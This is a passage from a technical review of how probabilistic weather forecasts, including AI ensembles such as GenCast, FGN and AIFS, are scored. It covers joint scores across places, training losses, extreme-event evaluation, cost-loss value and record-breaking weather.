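Equal padding on both sides cannot remove a bias either. If a forecast has the right spread but is too cold by one standard deviation, the padded interval must be 39% wider than the correct one to reach 90% coverage, and nearly all the observations outside it are on the warm side. Asch and colleagues suggest correcting the two ends separately. At rainy places with frequent dry periods, the rule also pushes coverage towards 90% when the correct interval would cover about 95%.

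Finally, the output consists of intervals, not an ensemble. Each place, variable, lead time and target level has its own padding, so the corrected forecast no longer contains the relationships between places that a user needs to estimate quantities such as total rainfall over a river basin.

### Comparison with classical post-processing

The older approach is ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which replaces the ensemble with a fitted distribution. For temperature, it issues a normal distribution with

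mean = a + b × (ensemble mean)

variance = c + d × (ensemble variance)

and chooses the four coefficients that minimize the CRPS over recent forecasts. The coefficient a removes a constant bias. The coefficient d rescales the spread, so in the example of settled and unsettled days, d = 4 restores 90% coverage on both kinds of day. The price is an assumption about the shape of the distribution. For rainfall, Asch and colleagues used a skewed distribution that puts some probability at exactly zero, and added data from neighbouring grid points.

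EMOS generally improved coverage, but the conformal intervals were closer to the target. The comparison favours the conformal method because it targets coverage directly, whereas EMOS targets the CRPS, and because it had a year of past forecasts, whereas EMOS had 30 days. GenCast's forecasts started daily, NeuralGCM's every third day and those of AIFS-ENS twice a week, so 30 days contain 30, 10 and about nine cases respectively. Nine cases are very few for estimating four coefficients. Asch and colleagues acknowledge that a more careful search for the settings might improve EMOS's results.

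Post-processing can also change how AI and physics-based ensembles compare. Price and colleagues scored raw forecasts and left open which kind of model would gain more from correction. Kocsis and Baran studied this by correcting wind forecasts from ECMWF's two operational ensembles with two methods. One was EMOS, using a normal distribution cut off at zero. The other was quantile regression, which estimates 50 separate quantiles from the ensemble's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and assumes no particular shape for the distribution.

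Statistical correction substantially narrowed the physics-based ensemble's lead, and the remaining differences were mostly significant only at short lead times, where the physics-based ensemble still led. Much of the gap between the raw forecasts therefore came from errors that a simple statistical model can learn from recent observations. The AI model's coarser grid is a plausible source of some of these errors, since its spacing is about 30 km and the physics-based model's is about 9 km. EMOS did better than quantile regression on most measures, especially at short lead times.

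In ECMWF's own evaluation, Lang and Magnusson also found that the physics-based ensemble was better than AIFS ENS against station measurements of wind speed in the year to February 2025. AIFS ENS was better for temperature at all lead times and for rainfall in the first half of the forecast. Both studies evaluated version 1 of AIFS ENS, which ECMWF upgraded in May 2026.

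## Does calibration at each place make the whole map right?

A forecast can have the right distribution at every place and still get the correlations between places wrong. Suppose the temperatures in two neighbouring towns each have a standard deviation of 1 degree, and their correlation is 0.9. One ensemble draws its members from this joint distribution. Another draws from the right distribution for each town, but independently. At either town the two ensembles are statistically identical, so they have the same CRPS (0.564), spread-skill ratio, coverage and flat rank histogram.

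They differ when a user needs to consider both towns together. A power company that serves both may care about the sum of the two temperatures. The true variance of the sum is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, so its standard deviation is 1.95 degrees. The independent members give a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41 degrees, and their 90% interval for the sum contains the outcome only 77% of the time. If each town has a 10% chance of dangerous heat, the true chance of dangerous heat in both is about 7%, but the independent members give 1%.

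ECMWF's memo on river forecasting shows the opposite error, in which values vary together too closely. Its example is an artificial ten-day forecast of river flow with 11 members, which have fairly similar total volumes of water but peak on different days. The memo builds a second ensemble by sorting the 11 flows on each day and joining the lowest values into one member, the next lowest into another, and so on. Every day still has the same 11 values, so the daily CRPS is the same for both ensembles, at 15 to 45 m³/s depending on the day. But the members of the second ensemble have similar peak times and very different volumes.

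| Quantity | CRPS of original members | CRPS of rebuilt members |
|---|---|---|
| Flow on each day (m³/s) | 15 to 45 | 15 to 45 |
| Total of the ten daily flows (m³/s) | 127 | 438 |
| Variance of flow over the ten days (m³/s)² | 8.2 | 31.5 |

This is a single artificial case, so the size of the gap is only an illustration. The mistake is common, according to the memo, because people often read a chart of daily quantiles as if each line were a possible future. Models that correct or predict each day separately can make the same error. A physics-based river model conserves water from one day to the next, but a statistical model is not guaranteed to.

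### Scoring a quantity that combines places

The simplest remedy is to compute the combined quantity for each member and then apply the ordinary CRPS to the results. If g is a function that turns a whole map or sequence into one number, the score is

CRPS_g = CRPS of g(x₁), …, g(x_M) against g(y)

where x₁ to x_M are the members and y is the truth. The function might be a total, a maximum or a wind speed computed from its eastward and northward components. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation*, show that such scores remain proper, and so do sums of them with positive weights. They are not strictly proper for the whole map, because a forecast needs only the right distribution of g to get the best expected score.

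The choice of function therefore matters. In the two-town example, the CRPS of the independent members is 2% worse than that of the true distribution for the sum of the towns, but 53% worse for the difference. The true difference has a standard deviation of 0.45, while the independent members give 1.41. Totals over more places are more sensitive to the missing correlation. With ten towns, each pair correlated at 0.9, independent members score 16% worse on the sum.

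Evaluators often score weather maps with pooled CRPS. They cover the globe with overlapping circles, take the average or maximum of the forecast inside each circle, and compute the CRPS of that value. The average depends on whether errors at different places add up or cancel, and the maximum depends on whether ensemble members contain realistic peaks.

Smaller errors at each place also improve the pooled CRPS, so a better pooled score alone does not show better dependence between places. One way to separate the two effects is to shuffle the ensemble members independently at each place and score the result. Shuffling leaves the CRPS at each place unchanged but removes the dependence between places, so the change in the pooled score measures how much the dependence contributed.

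### Scoring all places at once

The energy score, which Gneiting and Raftery proposed, extends the CRPS from one number to many. It replaces the absolute difference with the straight-line distance between two lists of values:

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

Here y is the list of true values, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared differences. When the list has only one value, the score is the CRPS. The score is strictly proper, so only the true joint distribution gets the best expected score. When the list mixes temperatures and pressures, an evaluator has to put them on a common scale, or the variable with the largest numbers dominates the distance.

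The energy score changes little when the correlations are wrong. The average squared distance between two independent draws is twice the sum of the variances at each place, so it does not depend on correlation. The score averages the distance itself, which depends on correlation only weakly. Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, calculated the largest possible effect for normal distributions with the right means and variances. If two values are perfectly correlated and the forecast treats them as independent, the score is only 7.4% worse. With more values the limit rises, but it always stays below 15%. For a true correlation of 0.8 and a forecast correlation of 0.4, the score is less than 2% worse.

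The variogram score concentrates on differences between places. Scheuerer and Hamill (2015), in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, introduced it because of the energy score's weakness. Summed over pairs of places i and j, it is

VS = Σ wᵢⱼ ( |yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ )²

The power p is usually 0.5 or 1, and the weights wᵢⱼ let the evaluator emphasize pairs that should be closely related. In the two-town example with p = 1, the scores compare as follows.

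| Expected score | True joint distribution | Independent members | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS at each town | 0.564 | 0.564 | None |
| CRPS of the sum | 1.100 | 1.124 | 2% worse |
| CRPS of the difference | 0.252 | 0.386 | 53% worse |
| Energy score | 0.827 | 0.863 | 4% worse |
| Variogram score | 0.073 | 0.668 | 9 times as large |

The variogram score also misses some errors, because it is proper but not strictly proper. Adding 10 degrees to every place in every member leaves it unchanged, since the differences between places stay the same. It also ignores the sign of a difference, so a forecast that puts the warm air on the wrong side of a front can get a perfect score. Errors in spread and correlation can cancel too. If each town's forecast variance is 2 instead of 1 and the correlation is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the differences between the towns still have the right distribution.

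### Does a small change in the score matter?

Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, dispute the conclusion that the energy score is poor at detecting wrong correlations. They argue for judging it by whether the difference in score between two forecasts stands out from chance variation, rather than by the percentage change. They measure this by dividing the average difference by its standard error, and a ratio above 2 is usually taken as significant.

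They repeated Pinson and Tastu's simulation with 512 cases and 16,384 members per forecast. When the true correlation was 0, the energy score gave a value of about 4 or more once the forecast correlation reached 0.4 or −0.5. The variogram score reached that value at 0.6 or −0.5. The Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses only the mean and the covariances and is ideal for normal distributions, reached it at 0.4 or −0.4. By this measure the energy score was nearly as good as the Dawid–Sebastiani score, the best available, and slightly better than the variogram score, though the variogram score improved when the true correlation was high.

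Ziel and Berk also built a score that shows why percentage changes in scores mislead. A copula is the part of a joint distribution that describes only dependence, after each variable has been converted to ranks. They applied the energy score to the copula and multiplied the result by the average CRPS. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.3, this combined score worsened by about 12% and the plain energy score by only 5%. But the plain energy score gave stronger evidence that the difference between the two forecasts was not due to chance.

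The argument holds for two values and thousands of members. Weather ensembles have about 50 members and their maps have up to a million points, so sampling noise is larger and scoring takes more computation. Pinson and Tastu scored a year of hourly wind power forecasts for 645 combinations of place and lead time. With only ten members per forecast, the calculation took more than 12 hours on eight processor cores. Reporting several scores with uncertainty estimates is sensible because a small difference in the energy score can be real, and a large difference in the variogram score gives no information about bias.

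### Rank histograms for whole maps

A rank histogram needs one number per member, so evaluators first convert every member's map and the true map to numbers with the same function, called a pre-rank function. They then rank the truth's number among the members' numbers. If the truth is exchangeable with the members, the histogram is flat for every pre-rank function. But a flat histogram for one function is evidence of calibration only for the feature that function measures.

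When the pre-rank function is the sum of the two towns' values, the histogram in the two-town example is U-shaped, with 18% of cases in each of the lowest and highest tenths. When it is the size of the difference between the two values, 31% of cases fall in the lowest tenth and only 3% in the upper half, because the true values at the two towns are much closer to each other than the values in each ensemble member are.

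*Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) proposes a pre-rank function for dependence. For values at equally spaced places or times, it is

−(average of ½(xᵢ − xᵢ₊ₕ)²) / (variance of the values within the map)

where h is the distance between the points in each pair. A higher value means that points h steps apart are more alike. If the truth usually ranks high, the members understate the dependence at that distance. Dividing by the variance makes the result less sensitive to errors in spread, which the variogram alone would mix with errors in dependence. The histogram shows the direction of a fault, which a score does not, but it does not measure accuracy and cannot rank two forecasting systems.

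### Power spectra

A power spectrum shows how much of a map's variation occurs at each wavelength. An evaluator writes the map as a sum of waves on the sphere and adds up the squared amplitudes of the waves that share a wavenumber ℓ, which is roughly the number of waves that fit around the globe:

P(ℓ) = Σₘ |aₗₘ|²

Here aₗₘ is the amplitude of one wave, and m labels its orientation. A wavenumber of 400 corresponds to a wavelength of about 100 km.

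The two-town example has only two "wavelengths". The sum of the temperatures represents the large scale and the difference represents the small scale. The true variance is 3.8 for the sum and 0.2 for the difference, while the independent members have a variance of 2 for both. That is about half the right variance at the large scale and ten times the right variance at the small scale.

Spectra are most useful for detecting blur. A model that minimizes squared error does best by forecasting the average of the possible outcomes, which smooths out storms and fronts whose position is uncertain. The resulting maps have too little power at short wavelengths. Price and colleagues found that the spectra of GenCast's individual members closely match ERA5's at lead times of 1 and 15 days, while its ensemble mean and GraphCast's single forecasts are blurred.

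A spectrum contains no information about where the waves are. Moving them at random leaves the spectrum unchanged but can turn a sharp front into scattered noise. A spectrum also doesn't measure accuracy, since a real weather map from last month has a realistic spectrum but is a poor forecast for tomorrow.

### GenCast on pooled maps

Price and colleagues tested GenCast on circles from 120 to 3,828 km across, for 5,400 combinations of variable, height, lead time and circle size. They compared it with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and with an ensemble they made by perturbing GraphCast's starting states. The table gives the share of targets on which each AI ensemble had a better CRPS than ECMWF's. GenCast's figure for single places includes only significant differences.

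| Ensemble | Single places | Average within circles | Maximum within circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | 97.4% | 98.1% | 97.6% |
| Perturbed GraphCast | 27% | 23.9% | 7.0% |

GenCast keeps its advantage when forecasts are scored over circular regions, and its lead grows with the size of the circle. Perturbed GraphCast does much worse on regional maximums than at single places, as one would expect from blurred maps. For the maximum near-surface temperature in a circle, GenCast was about 25% better than ECMWF's ensemble at short lead times, and the two were close from about day 8.

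A second test used regional wind power, which matters to grid operators. Price and colleagues converted forecast wind speeds at 5,344 wind farms to power with a standard curve, then added up the power within circles of 120, 240 and 480 km. GenCast's CRPS was about 20% better than that of ECMWF's ensemble for the first two days and 10% to 20% better from day 2 to day 4. The improvement remained significant up to day 10. The test involves both the dependence between farms and the conversion of wind to power, but it is simplified because it uses winds at 10 m and an idealized curve.

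### Why FGN's maps hold together

GenCast is trained to produce whole maps. FGN's training only scores each place, variable and height separately, so its objective doesn't penalize unrealistic combinations of values. Alet and colleagues point out that a separate model for each location could reach the best possible score with no dependence between places, so they tested FGN on several combined quantities.

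| Quantity | FGN's average gain in CRPS over GenCast |
|---|---|
| Single places | 6.5% |
| Average within circles | 8.7% |
| Maximum within circles | 7.5% |
| Wind speed at 10 m, from its two components | 4.8% |
| Height difference between the 300 and 500 hPa surfaces | 7.8% |

FGN scored better on 99.9% of the average-pooled targets and 99% of the maximum-pooled ones. Smaller errors explain part of these gains. But the ten-town example suggests that if FGN's forecasts for different places were unrelated, its pooled scores would worsen by far more than the 6.5% it gains at single places.

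FGN's full training runs over several forecast steps, which could teach it spatial structure indirectly, since an unrealistic map at one step tends to cause errors at the next. But the smaller version that Alet and colleagues trained only on single steps also generally beat GenCast on the pooled and derived quantities, so scoring each place separately was enough for this network to learn useful dependence between places.

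Their explanation is that the network receives very little randomness. At each step, one vector of 32 random numbers produces all the differences between members in an output of 87 million values. The same vector affects the calculation everywhere on the globe, so the network cannot add separate noise at each place. Alet and colleagues speculate that, under this constraint, the easiest way to get the forecast right at every place is to learn how the weather in different places is related.

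The constraint does not guarantee the right answer. Suppose a network turns a single random number z into the temperatures of the two towns. If it issues z for both, the correlation is 1 instead of 0.9. If it issues z for one town and −z for the other, the correlation is −1 and the sum never varies. Both forecasts have perfect scores at each town. FGN presumably avoids the second kind of error because its network applies the same learned rules at every location, so neighbouring places with similar weather respond to the noise in similar ways.

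The maps also have visible faults. Some humidity forecasts show a faint honeycomb pattern that matches the network's internal mesh, and the spectra of smoother fields have a spike near a wavelength of 100 km. Alet and colleagues suggest that 32 random numbers may be slightly too few and force false correlations between nearby points. During development, the team found a more serious problem in the average spectra for 2022, which showed that one of the networks produced some unstable forecasts, and they trained a replacement.

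### Training on several scales

ECMWF's approach is to change the training score. Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025), in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, first show that a score computed separately at each place can miss errors in wavelength. Over 4,000 repetitions, they scored eight-member ensembles of randomly positioned sine waves against a true sine wave, also randomly positioned. The fair CRPS did not depend on the forecast wavelength, because at any fixed point a randomly placed sine wave has the same distribution of values whether it is long or short.

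Their remedy is to split each map into scales and score each one. With two scales and a smoothing operation D, the loss is

ζ₁ × CRPS of D(x) against D(y) + ζ₂ × CRPS of x − D(x) against y − D(y)

averaged over all grid points, where ζ₁ and ζ₂ are weights. The first term scores the smoothed map and the second the remaining detail. For the two towns, the smoothed value is their average and the detail is half their difference. With equal weights, the loss is 12% worse for independent members than for the true distribution, while the ordinary loss does not change. In the sine wave test, a version with three scales was lowest at the correct wavelength.

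Lang and colleagues then trained two versions of AIFS-CRPS that differed only in this loss and ran eight-member forecasts for every day of 2019. Their CRPS was nearly identical in all regions. But the version with the ordinary loss had more small-scale variation than ERA5, most clearly in the height of the 500 hPa surface, and the version with the two-scale loss was much closer. The spectra used for this comparison come from only 11 start dates and one member each, but the difference also showed in individual maps. Two models can therefore have nearly the same CRPS at single places while one produces more realistic weather.

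In a later ECMWF study, *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) compared a wider range of training scores. They trained three versions of a coarse model, with a grid spacing of about 1°, on data from 1979 to 2020 and tested them on data from 2022.

| Training score | What it scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Almost fair CRPS | Each grid point separately | Similar to the others outside the tropics |
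| Fair energy score | The whole globe as one list of values | Somewhat worse in the tropics |
| Graph energy score | Each point together with its 16 nearest neighbours | Best in the tropics |

The graph energy score is not strictly proper on its own, because two forecasts can agree within every neighbourhood but differ in how distant regions relate. The team therefore added a tenth of the global energy score to it. The models ranked in the same order when tested with the energy scores instead of the CRPS.

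They then trained smaller models with 12 different losses and compared the spectra of the forecasts' changes from their starting states, using 84 start dates. The ordinary CRPS and the global energy score both controlled small-scale variation poorly. The energy score was no better than the CRPS, which is consistent with its weak response to wrong correlations. Every loss that treated scales separately did better, whether it used smoothed maps or waves. The weight given to each scale and variable mattered at least as much as the choice of score. Adding a wave-based term helped less than the multi-scale losses until the team also weighted its wavebands.

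These models were small and coarse, and larger ones trained for longer might depend less on the choice of loss. ECMWF's operational AI ensemble already uses the multi-scale loss. All the losses in the 2026 study score one variable at a time, so they do not directly reward the right relationship between, for example, wind and pressure. Checking that relationship requires scores for derived quantities, such as those Alet and colleagues used for FGN.

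## How are forecasts of extreme weather scored?

The CRPS integrates over all thresholds, and extreme ones contribute very little to it. Suppose a daily temperature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and a forecaster issues that distribution every day. Thresholds above the 99th percentile contribute only 0.6% of the average score. A second forecaster issues the same distribution but moves the top 1% of probability down to the 99th percentile and gives anything hotter zero probability. This raises the average CRPS by about 0.003%, far too little to detect, even though the second forecast is useless for heat warnings.

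### Why scoring only the extreme days fails

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that scoring only the days on which an extreme occurred can make a perfect forecast look worse than an absurd one. They simulated 10,000 outcomes with a total variance of 1, a third of it from a predictable signal and the rest from noise. The perfect forecaster knows the signal, the climatological forecaster ignores it, and an "extremist" knows it but adds 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast.

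| Forecaster | Mean CRPS, all cases | Mean CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Climatological | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

A forecaster who exaggerates the risk of extremes scores best on the extreme days because selecting only those days discards all the false alarms. This selection is equivalent to multiplying each score by 1 if the outcome was extreme and by 0 if it was not. Forecasters then do best by issuing the true distribution with everything below the threshold removed, so one who believes a heatwave has a 5% chance should forecast it as certain to get the best score.

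Scoring only the extreme cases can also produce nonsensical rankings with real data. Lerch and colleagues scored four models of US inflation only on the quarters with the highest inflation, about a tenth of the total. All four appeared to forecast inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter. The problem is smaller when the outcome is highly predictable. In the simulations, when the noise was weak, the extremist lost even on the extreme cases.

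### How to read coverage on extreme days

Coverage has the same problem. In the toy atmosphere from the first section, where the signal μ and the noise each have variance 1, the ideal forecaster's 90% interval is μ ± 1.64. On the hottest 5% of days, that interval contains the outcome only 60% of the time.

An extremely warm day usually results from both a warm signal and a large positive noise term. On days that turn out 3 degrees above normal, the signal averages 1.5 degrees and the noise supplies the other 1.5. Selecting hot days therefore selects days with large positive noise, when the outcome is likely to lie above the forecast interval even though nothing is wrong with the forecast.

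The size of the effect depends on how much of the variance is predictable. The table gives the coverage of a perfect forecast's 90% interval.

| Predictable share of the variance | Coverage, all days | Coverage, outcomes above the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 84% |
| 50% | 90% | 60% |
| 20% | 90% | 37% |
| None (climatology) | 90% | 0% |

Coverage on extreme days therefore falls with lead time even if the ensemble stays perfectly calibrated. Asch and colleagues found lower coverage on extremes than overall in all three AI models they tested, but the drop alone is not evidence of a fault.

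An evaluator can use the ensemble itself to estimate how much coverage should drop for extreme outcomes. The evaluator treats one member as the truth, keeps the cases in which it exceeds the members' own 95th percentile, and counts how often the interval from the remaining members contains it, then repeats this for every member. If the ensemble is exchangeable with the truth, real outcomes should give the same coverage, apart from chance and errors in the reference data. Only a larger difference points to a fault in the ensemble.

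The simpler solution is to select cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. In the toy atmosphere, if we keep the 5% of days with the highest μ, the interval covers 90% of outcomes, because the noise does not depend on μ. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, illustrates this difference with supermarket sales. For items that sold nothing on a given day, every forecast was too high, since expected sales cannot be negative. But if we group items by their forecast sales, the average sales in each group should match the forecast. Similarly, a reliability diagram for temperatures above the 99th percentile groups cases by their forecast probability.

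### The threshold-weighted CRPS

A score can emphasize extremes without discarding any cases. The threshold-weighted CRPS gives each threshold x a weight w(x), which is never negative:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

The weight depends on the threshold and not on the outcome, so the score is a weighted sum of Brier scores and remains proper. The evaluator must choose the weights without looking at the outcomes.

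The simplest choice is a weight of 1 above some limit r and 0 below it. For an ensemble, this equals the ordinary CRPS after raising any member or observation below r to r. For the earlier ensemble of 18, 20 and 23 degrees with an observation of 21, setting r to 20 changes the members to 20, 20 and 23 and lowers the score from 0.889 to 0.667. If the observation had been 19, or any other value below 20, the score would be 0.333, because the member at 23 would be a false alarm.

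In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, this score puts the forecasters back in the right order. With r at the 95th percentile, the perfect forecaster has a mean score of 0.018, the climatological forecaster 0.019 and the extremist 0.575.

The evaluator's main choices about the weights are where to set the limit r and whether the weight should jump or rise gradually there. Evaluators usually set the limit separately for each place and season, for example at the 99th percentile of the local climatology, since 35 degrees is extreme in Oslo but not in Seville. With a jump, two forecasts that differ only below r get the same score. Lerch and colleagues also tried a weight that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 around r, following a normal distribution function. The climatological forecaster then scored 0.062 and the perfect one 0.053, a clearer difference than with the jump, partly because the smooth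 weight also counts ordinary weather. Evaluators should also report the ordinary CRPS, because the weighted score ignores most of the distribution.

A weighted score falls as the limit rises because fewer thresholds count, so a lower score at a higher limit does not mean the forecasts are better. Comparisons across limits require a reference forecast scored with the same weights.

The Brier score for exceeding a single threshold is simpler and depends on whether the event occurred but not on how severe it was. Price and colleagues used it to compare GenCast with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on high temperature and high wind above the 99th, 99.9th and 99.99th percentiles, and on low temperature and low pressure below the matching low percentiles. GenCast scored significantly better in every case except some of the low-pressure ones.

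### What no score can establish about the tails

Even a weighted score changes little when a forecast's tail is wrong. The forecaster at the start of this section, who rules out everything above the 99th percentile, scores just 0.5% worse than the true distribution on a CRPS that counts only that region. Most of the score comes from uncertainty that every forecaster shares about which days will be extreme.

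Small samples make this worse. If no outcome in the test period exceeds the limit, the weighted score depends only on how much probability each forecast put above it, and the forecast that put less there always scores better. In one experiment, Lerch and colleagues drew 100 outcomes from a distribution with a heavy upper tail, where very large values are relatively common, and compared a forecast that partly captured this tail with one that did not. As the limit rose, significance tests based on the weighted CRPS stopped identifying the better forecast and more often favoured the worse one. Weighted scores had no consistent advantage over ordinary ones in detecting real differences between forecasts.

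*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that two forecasts with very different tails can have almost identical expected scores under any proper score, weighted or not. More data cannot remove this limit. Suppose a forecaster mixes the true distribution G with a small share λ of a distribution H that has a much heavier tail. As λ shrinks, the mixture's expected score approaches that of G. But however small λ is, H dominates the mixture far enough out, so the mixture's tail is as heavy as H's.

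For example, suppose the true distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and a forecast gives it 99.9% of the weight and gives the other 0.1% to a normal distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 10. The forecast's expected CRPS is about 0.0003% worse than that of the true distribution, yet it makes an outcome more than five true standard deviations above the mean about a thousand times as likely as it really is.

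The proof is about the shape of the tail beyond any fixed level. Evaluators can still use scores to compare the probabilities that two systems give to a specific event, such as a temperature above 40 degrees, if the event happens often enough in the test period.

### The value of a forecast to someone who must decide

The cost-loss model evaluates forecasts by their consequences. A user can pay a cost C to prepare for an event, or risk a loss L if the event comes and they have not prepared. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability of the event is above C/L. Relative economic value measures how much a forecast helps such a user:

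value = (expense with climatology − expense with the forecast) / (expense with climatology − expense with perfect knowledge)

It is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that is no better than climatology.

Suppose preparing for a cyclone costs 1, being hit unprepared costs 100, and cyclones occur in 50 of 10,000 cases. The climatological probability is 0.5%, which is below the cost-loss ratio C/L of 1%, so a user without a forecast never prepares and loses 5,000. A user with perfect forecasts prepares only for the 50 cyclones, at a total cost of 50. Two forecasts compare as follows.

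| Forecast | Times prepared | Cyclones caught | Expense | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 40 of 50 | 1,400 | 0.73 |
| B | 300 | 30 of 50 | 2,300 | 0.55 |

Forecast A has 33% more value than B. It is the better choice even though 90% of its alarms are false, because false alarms do this user little harm.

In the GenCast preprint, Price and colleagues used this ratio of 0.01 for forecasts of whether a cyclone would be at a given place and time. GenCast's relative economic value was higher than that of ECMWF's ensemble by 11% one day ahead, 38% three days ahead and 106% five days ahead. These percentages are relative gains, not savings, so a rise in value from 0.1 to 0.2 would be a gain of 100% even though both forecasts would be far from perfect. GenCast also had the higher value at other cost-loss ratios and at lead times up to seven days. For a one-day forecast of heat above the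 99.99th percentile, with a cost-loss ratio of 0.05, GenCast had 1.9 times the value of ECMWF's ensemble.

The smallest nonzero probability a 50-member ensemble can give is 2%. A user with a cost/loss ratio of 0.01 who takes the probabilities at face value therefore prepares whenever a single member has a cyclone at that place, so the result depends heavily on the most unusual members. Price and colleagues also used different references for the two systems, taking the true cyclone tracks from ERA5 for GenCast and from the ECMWF operational analysis for ECMWF's ensemble.

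The cost-loss model also gives the Brier score a practical meaning. Set L to 1 and consider users with every cost-loss ratio from 0 to 1, spread evenly. If the forecast probability is p and the outcome is o, their average expense above that of perfect knowledge is

½ (p − o)²

which is half the Brier score. Since the CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, it treats every threshold and every cost-loss ratio as equally important. A particular user has one ratio and a few relevant thresholds, so the system with the best CRPS may not be the best for them.

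*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared ECMWF's ensemble with ArchesWeatherGen, an AI diffusion model, using 50-member forecasts for 2021 on a 1.5° grid. In one task, a European grower decides whether to protect plants from frost. The two systems had similar CRPS for temperature 15 days ahead, but following the AI model cost up to 15% less for hardy plants, which only severe frost damages, and up to 11% more for sensitive plants. In a similar task on heat protection 10 days ahead, following the AI model cost up to 9% less at the highest temperature thresholds. The differences were small for a wind farm that must promise an amount of power in advance, a decision that depends on the whole range of wind speeds.

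Raeth and Ludwig also report a "cost gap", the difference between the cost a forecast implies and the cost actually incurred. They take its absolute value for each forecast before averaging, which makes it unreliable as a measure of calibration. Suppose an unprotected crop worth 10 has a 30% chance of frost. A forecast of 30% implies a cost of 3, and the gap averages 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.2. A forecast that rules out frost implies a cost of 0, and the gap averages only 3. The costs actually incurred are better evidence because they don't have this flaw. But they cover only one year, and Raeth and Ludwig chose the cost functions as plausible examples rather than measuring those of real users.

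Developers could also train a model on the errors that matter most to a user. In *Tailored postprocessing of ensemble forecasts with distributional regression networks*, Van den Bergh and Smet (2026) train a post-processing network with a CRPS that weights quantile levels instead of thresholds. One application is offshore wind power in Belgium. The weights penalize forecasts that are too high differently from those that are too low, to suit a user's cost-loss ratio. Their conference abstract gives no results. Training only on a threshold-weighted CRPS would be risky, because a weight of 0 below the threshold leaves the forecast for ordinary weather unconstrained.

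### Record-breaking weather

AI models learn from a few decades of weather, so they might fail in conditions more extreme than any in their training data. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a 2026 paper in *Science Advances*. They compared three AI models that issue single forecasts (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The AI models underestimated how often records fell and by how much, and their errors grew as the margin over the previous record increased. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have limited ability to extrapolate.

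Two studies from October 2026 dispute that conclusion. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that the three AI models issue single forecasts rather than distributions. A model that learns by minimizing squared error, as GraphCast does, forecasts the average of the possible outcomes, and even a perfect forecast of that average underestimates records. In the toy atmosphere, such a forecast is on average 1.5 degrees too low on days that reach 3 degrees above normal and 2 degrees too low on days that reach 4. Errors that grow with the extremity of the event are therefore not evidence that a model fails to extrapolate.

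Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, add that the physics-based forecast is a single simulation, so comparing it with a model that forecasts the average is unfair. This can explain why such a model predicts too few records, since an average varies less than the weather does. It does not fully explain why the physics-based forecast had smaller errors when records were broken. In the toy atmosphere, a single random draw from the true distribution has a larger error on extreme days than the average does. On a day that reaches 4 degrees above normal, the typical error is 2.3 degrees for the draw and 2.1 degrees for the average. The physics-based forecast must have had some other advantage on those days, such as finer resolution or a reference that favored it.

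For temperature, the result depends heavily on the reference data. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020, two days ahead. On heat and cold records, all three AI models had smaller errors than the physics-based forecast when measured against ERA5, but larger errors against ECMWF's operational analysis. On observed wind records, the physics-based forecast had smaller errors with every reference, so the AI models may have a real weakness there. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) compares the same models after recalibration, using a weighted version of the potential CRPS. The AI models, especially GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds.

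Ensembles allow a fairer test because they can give a record some probability even when their mean stays below it. Wessel and colleagues compared the operational versions of two AI models, GenCast and FGN, with ECMWF's ensemble over land in 2022, using ECMWF's operational analysis as the reference. For heat records three days ahead, the Brier score was 24% better for FGN and 21% better for GenCast than for ECMWF's ensemble. Statistical correction improved ECMWF's ensemble by 14%. With ERA5 as the reference, ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier score three days ahead, but not at 84 hours, when it is daytime over most land. ERA5 contains about 623,000 record-breaking cases and the operational analysis about 796,000, but only 317,000 are in both. Measured against data from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models scored better at three days, by 10% for FGN and 7% for GenCast.

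Wessel and colleagues found that 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the two AI models. This count includes only cases where a record occurred, so it can favor forecasts that are too warm. After statistical correction, ECMWF's ensemble missed 9% to 16% of records, about as few as the AI models, but it forecast records too often and still had worse Brier scores.

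Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles over land in 2022 on a 1.5° grid: FGN, U-Cast, ArchesWeatherGen and a small version of GenCast. Scored against ERA5, all four had a better threshold-weighted CRPS than ECMWF's ensemble for record heat and cold. Two days ahead, the gains were 18% to 34% for heat and 34% to 41% for cold. Ten days ahead, they were 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold. For record wind two days ahead, three of the models were 16% to 19% better than ECMWF's ensemble, and the small GenCast was 29% worse.

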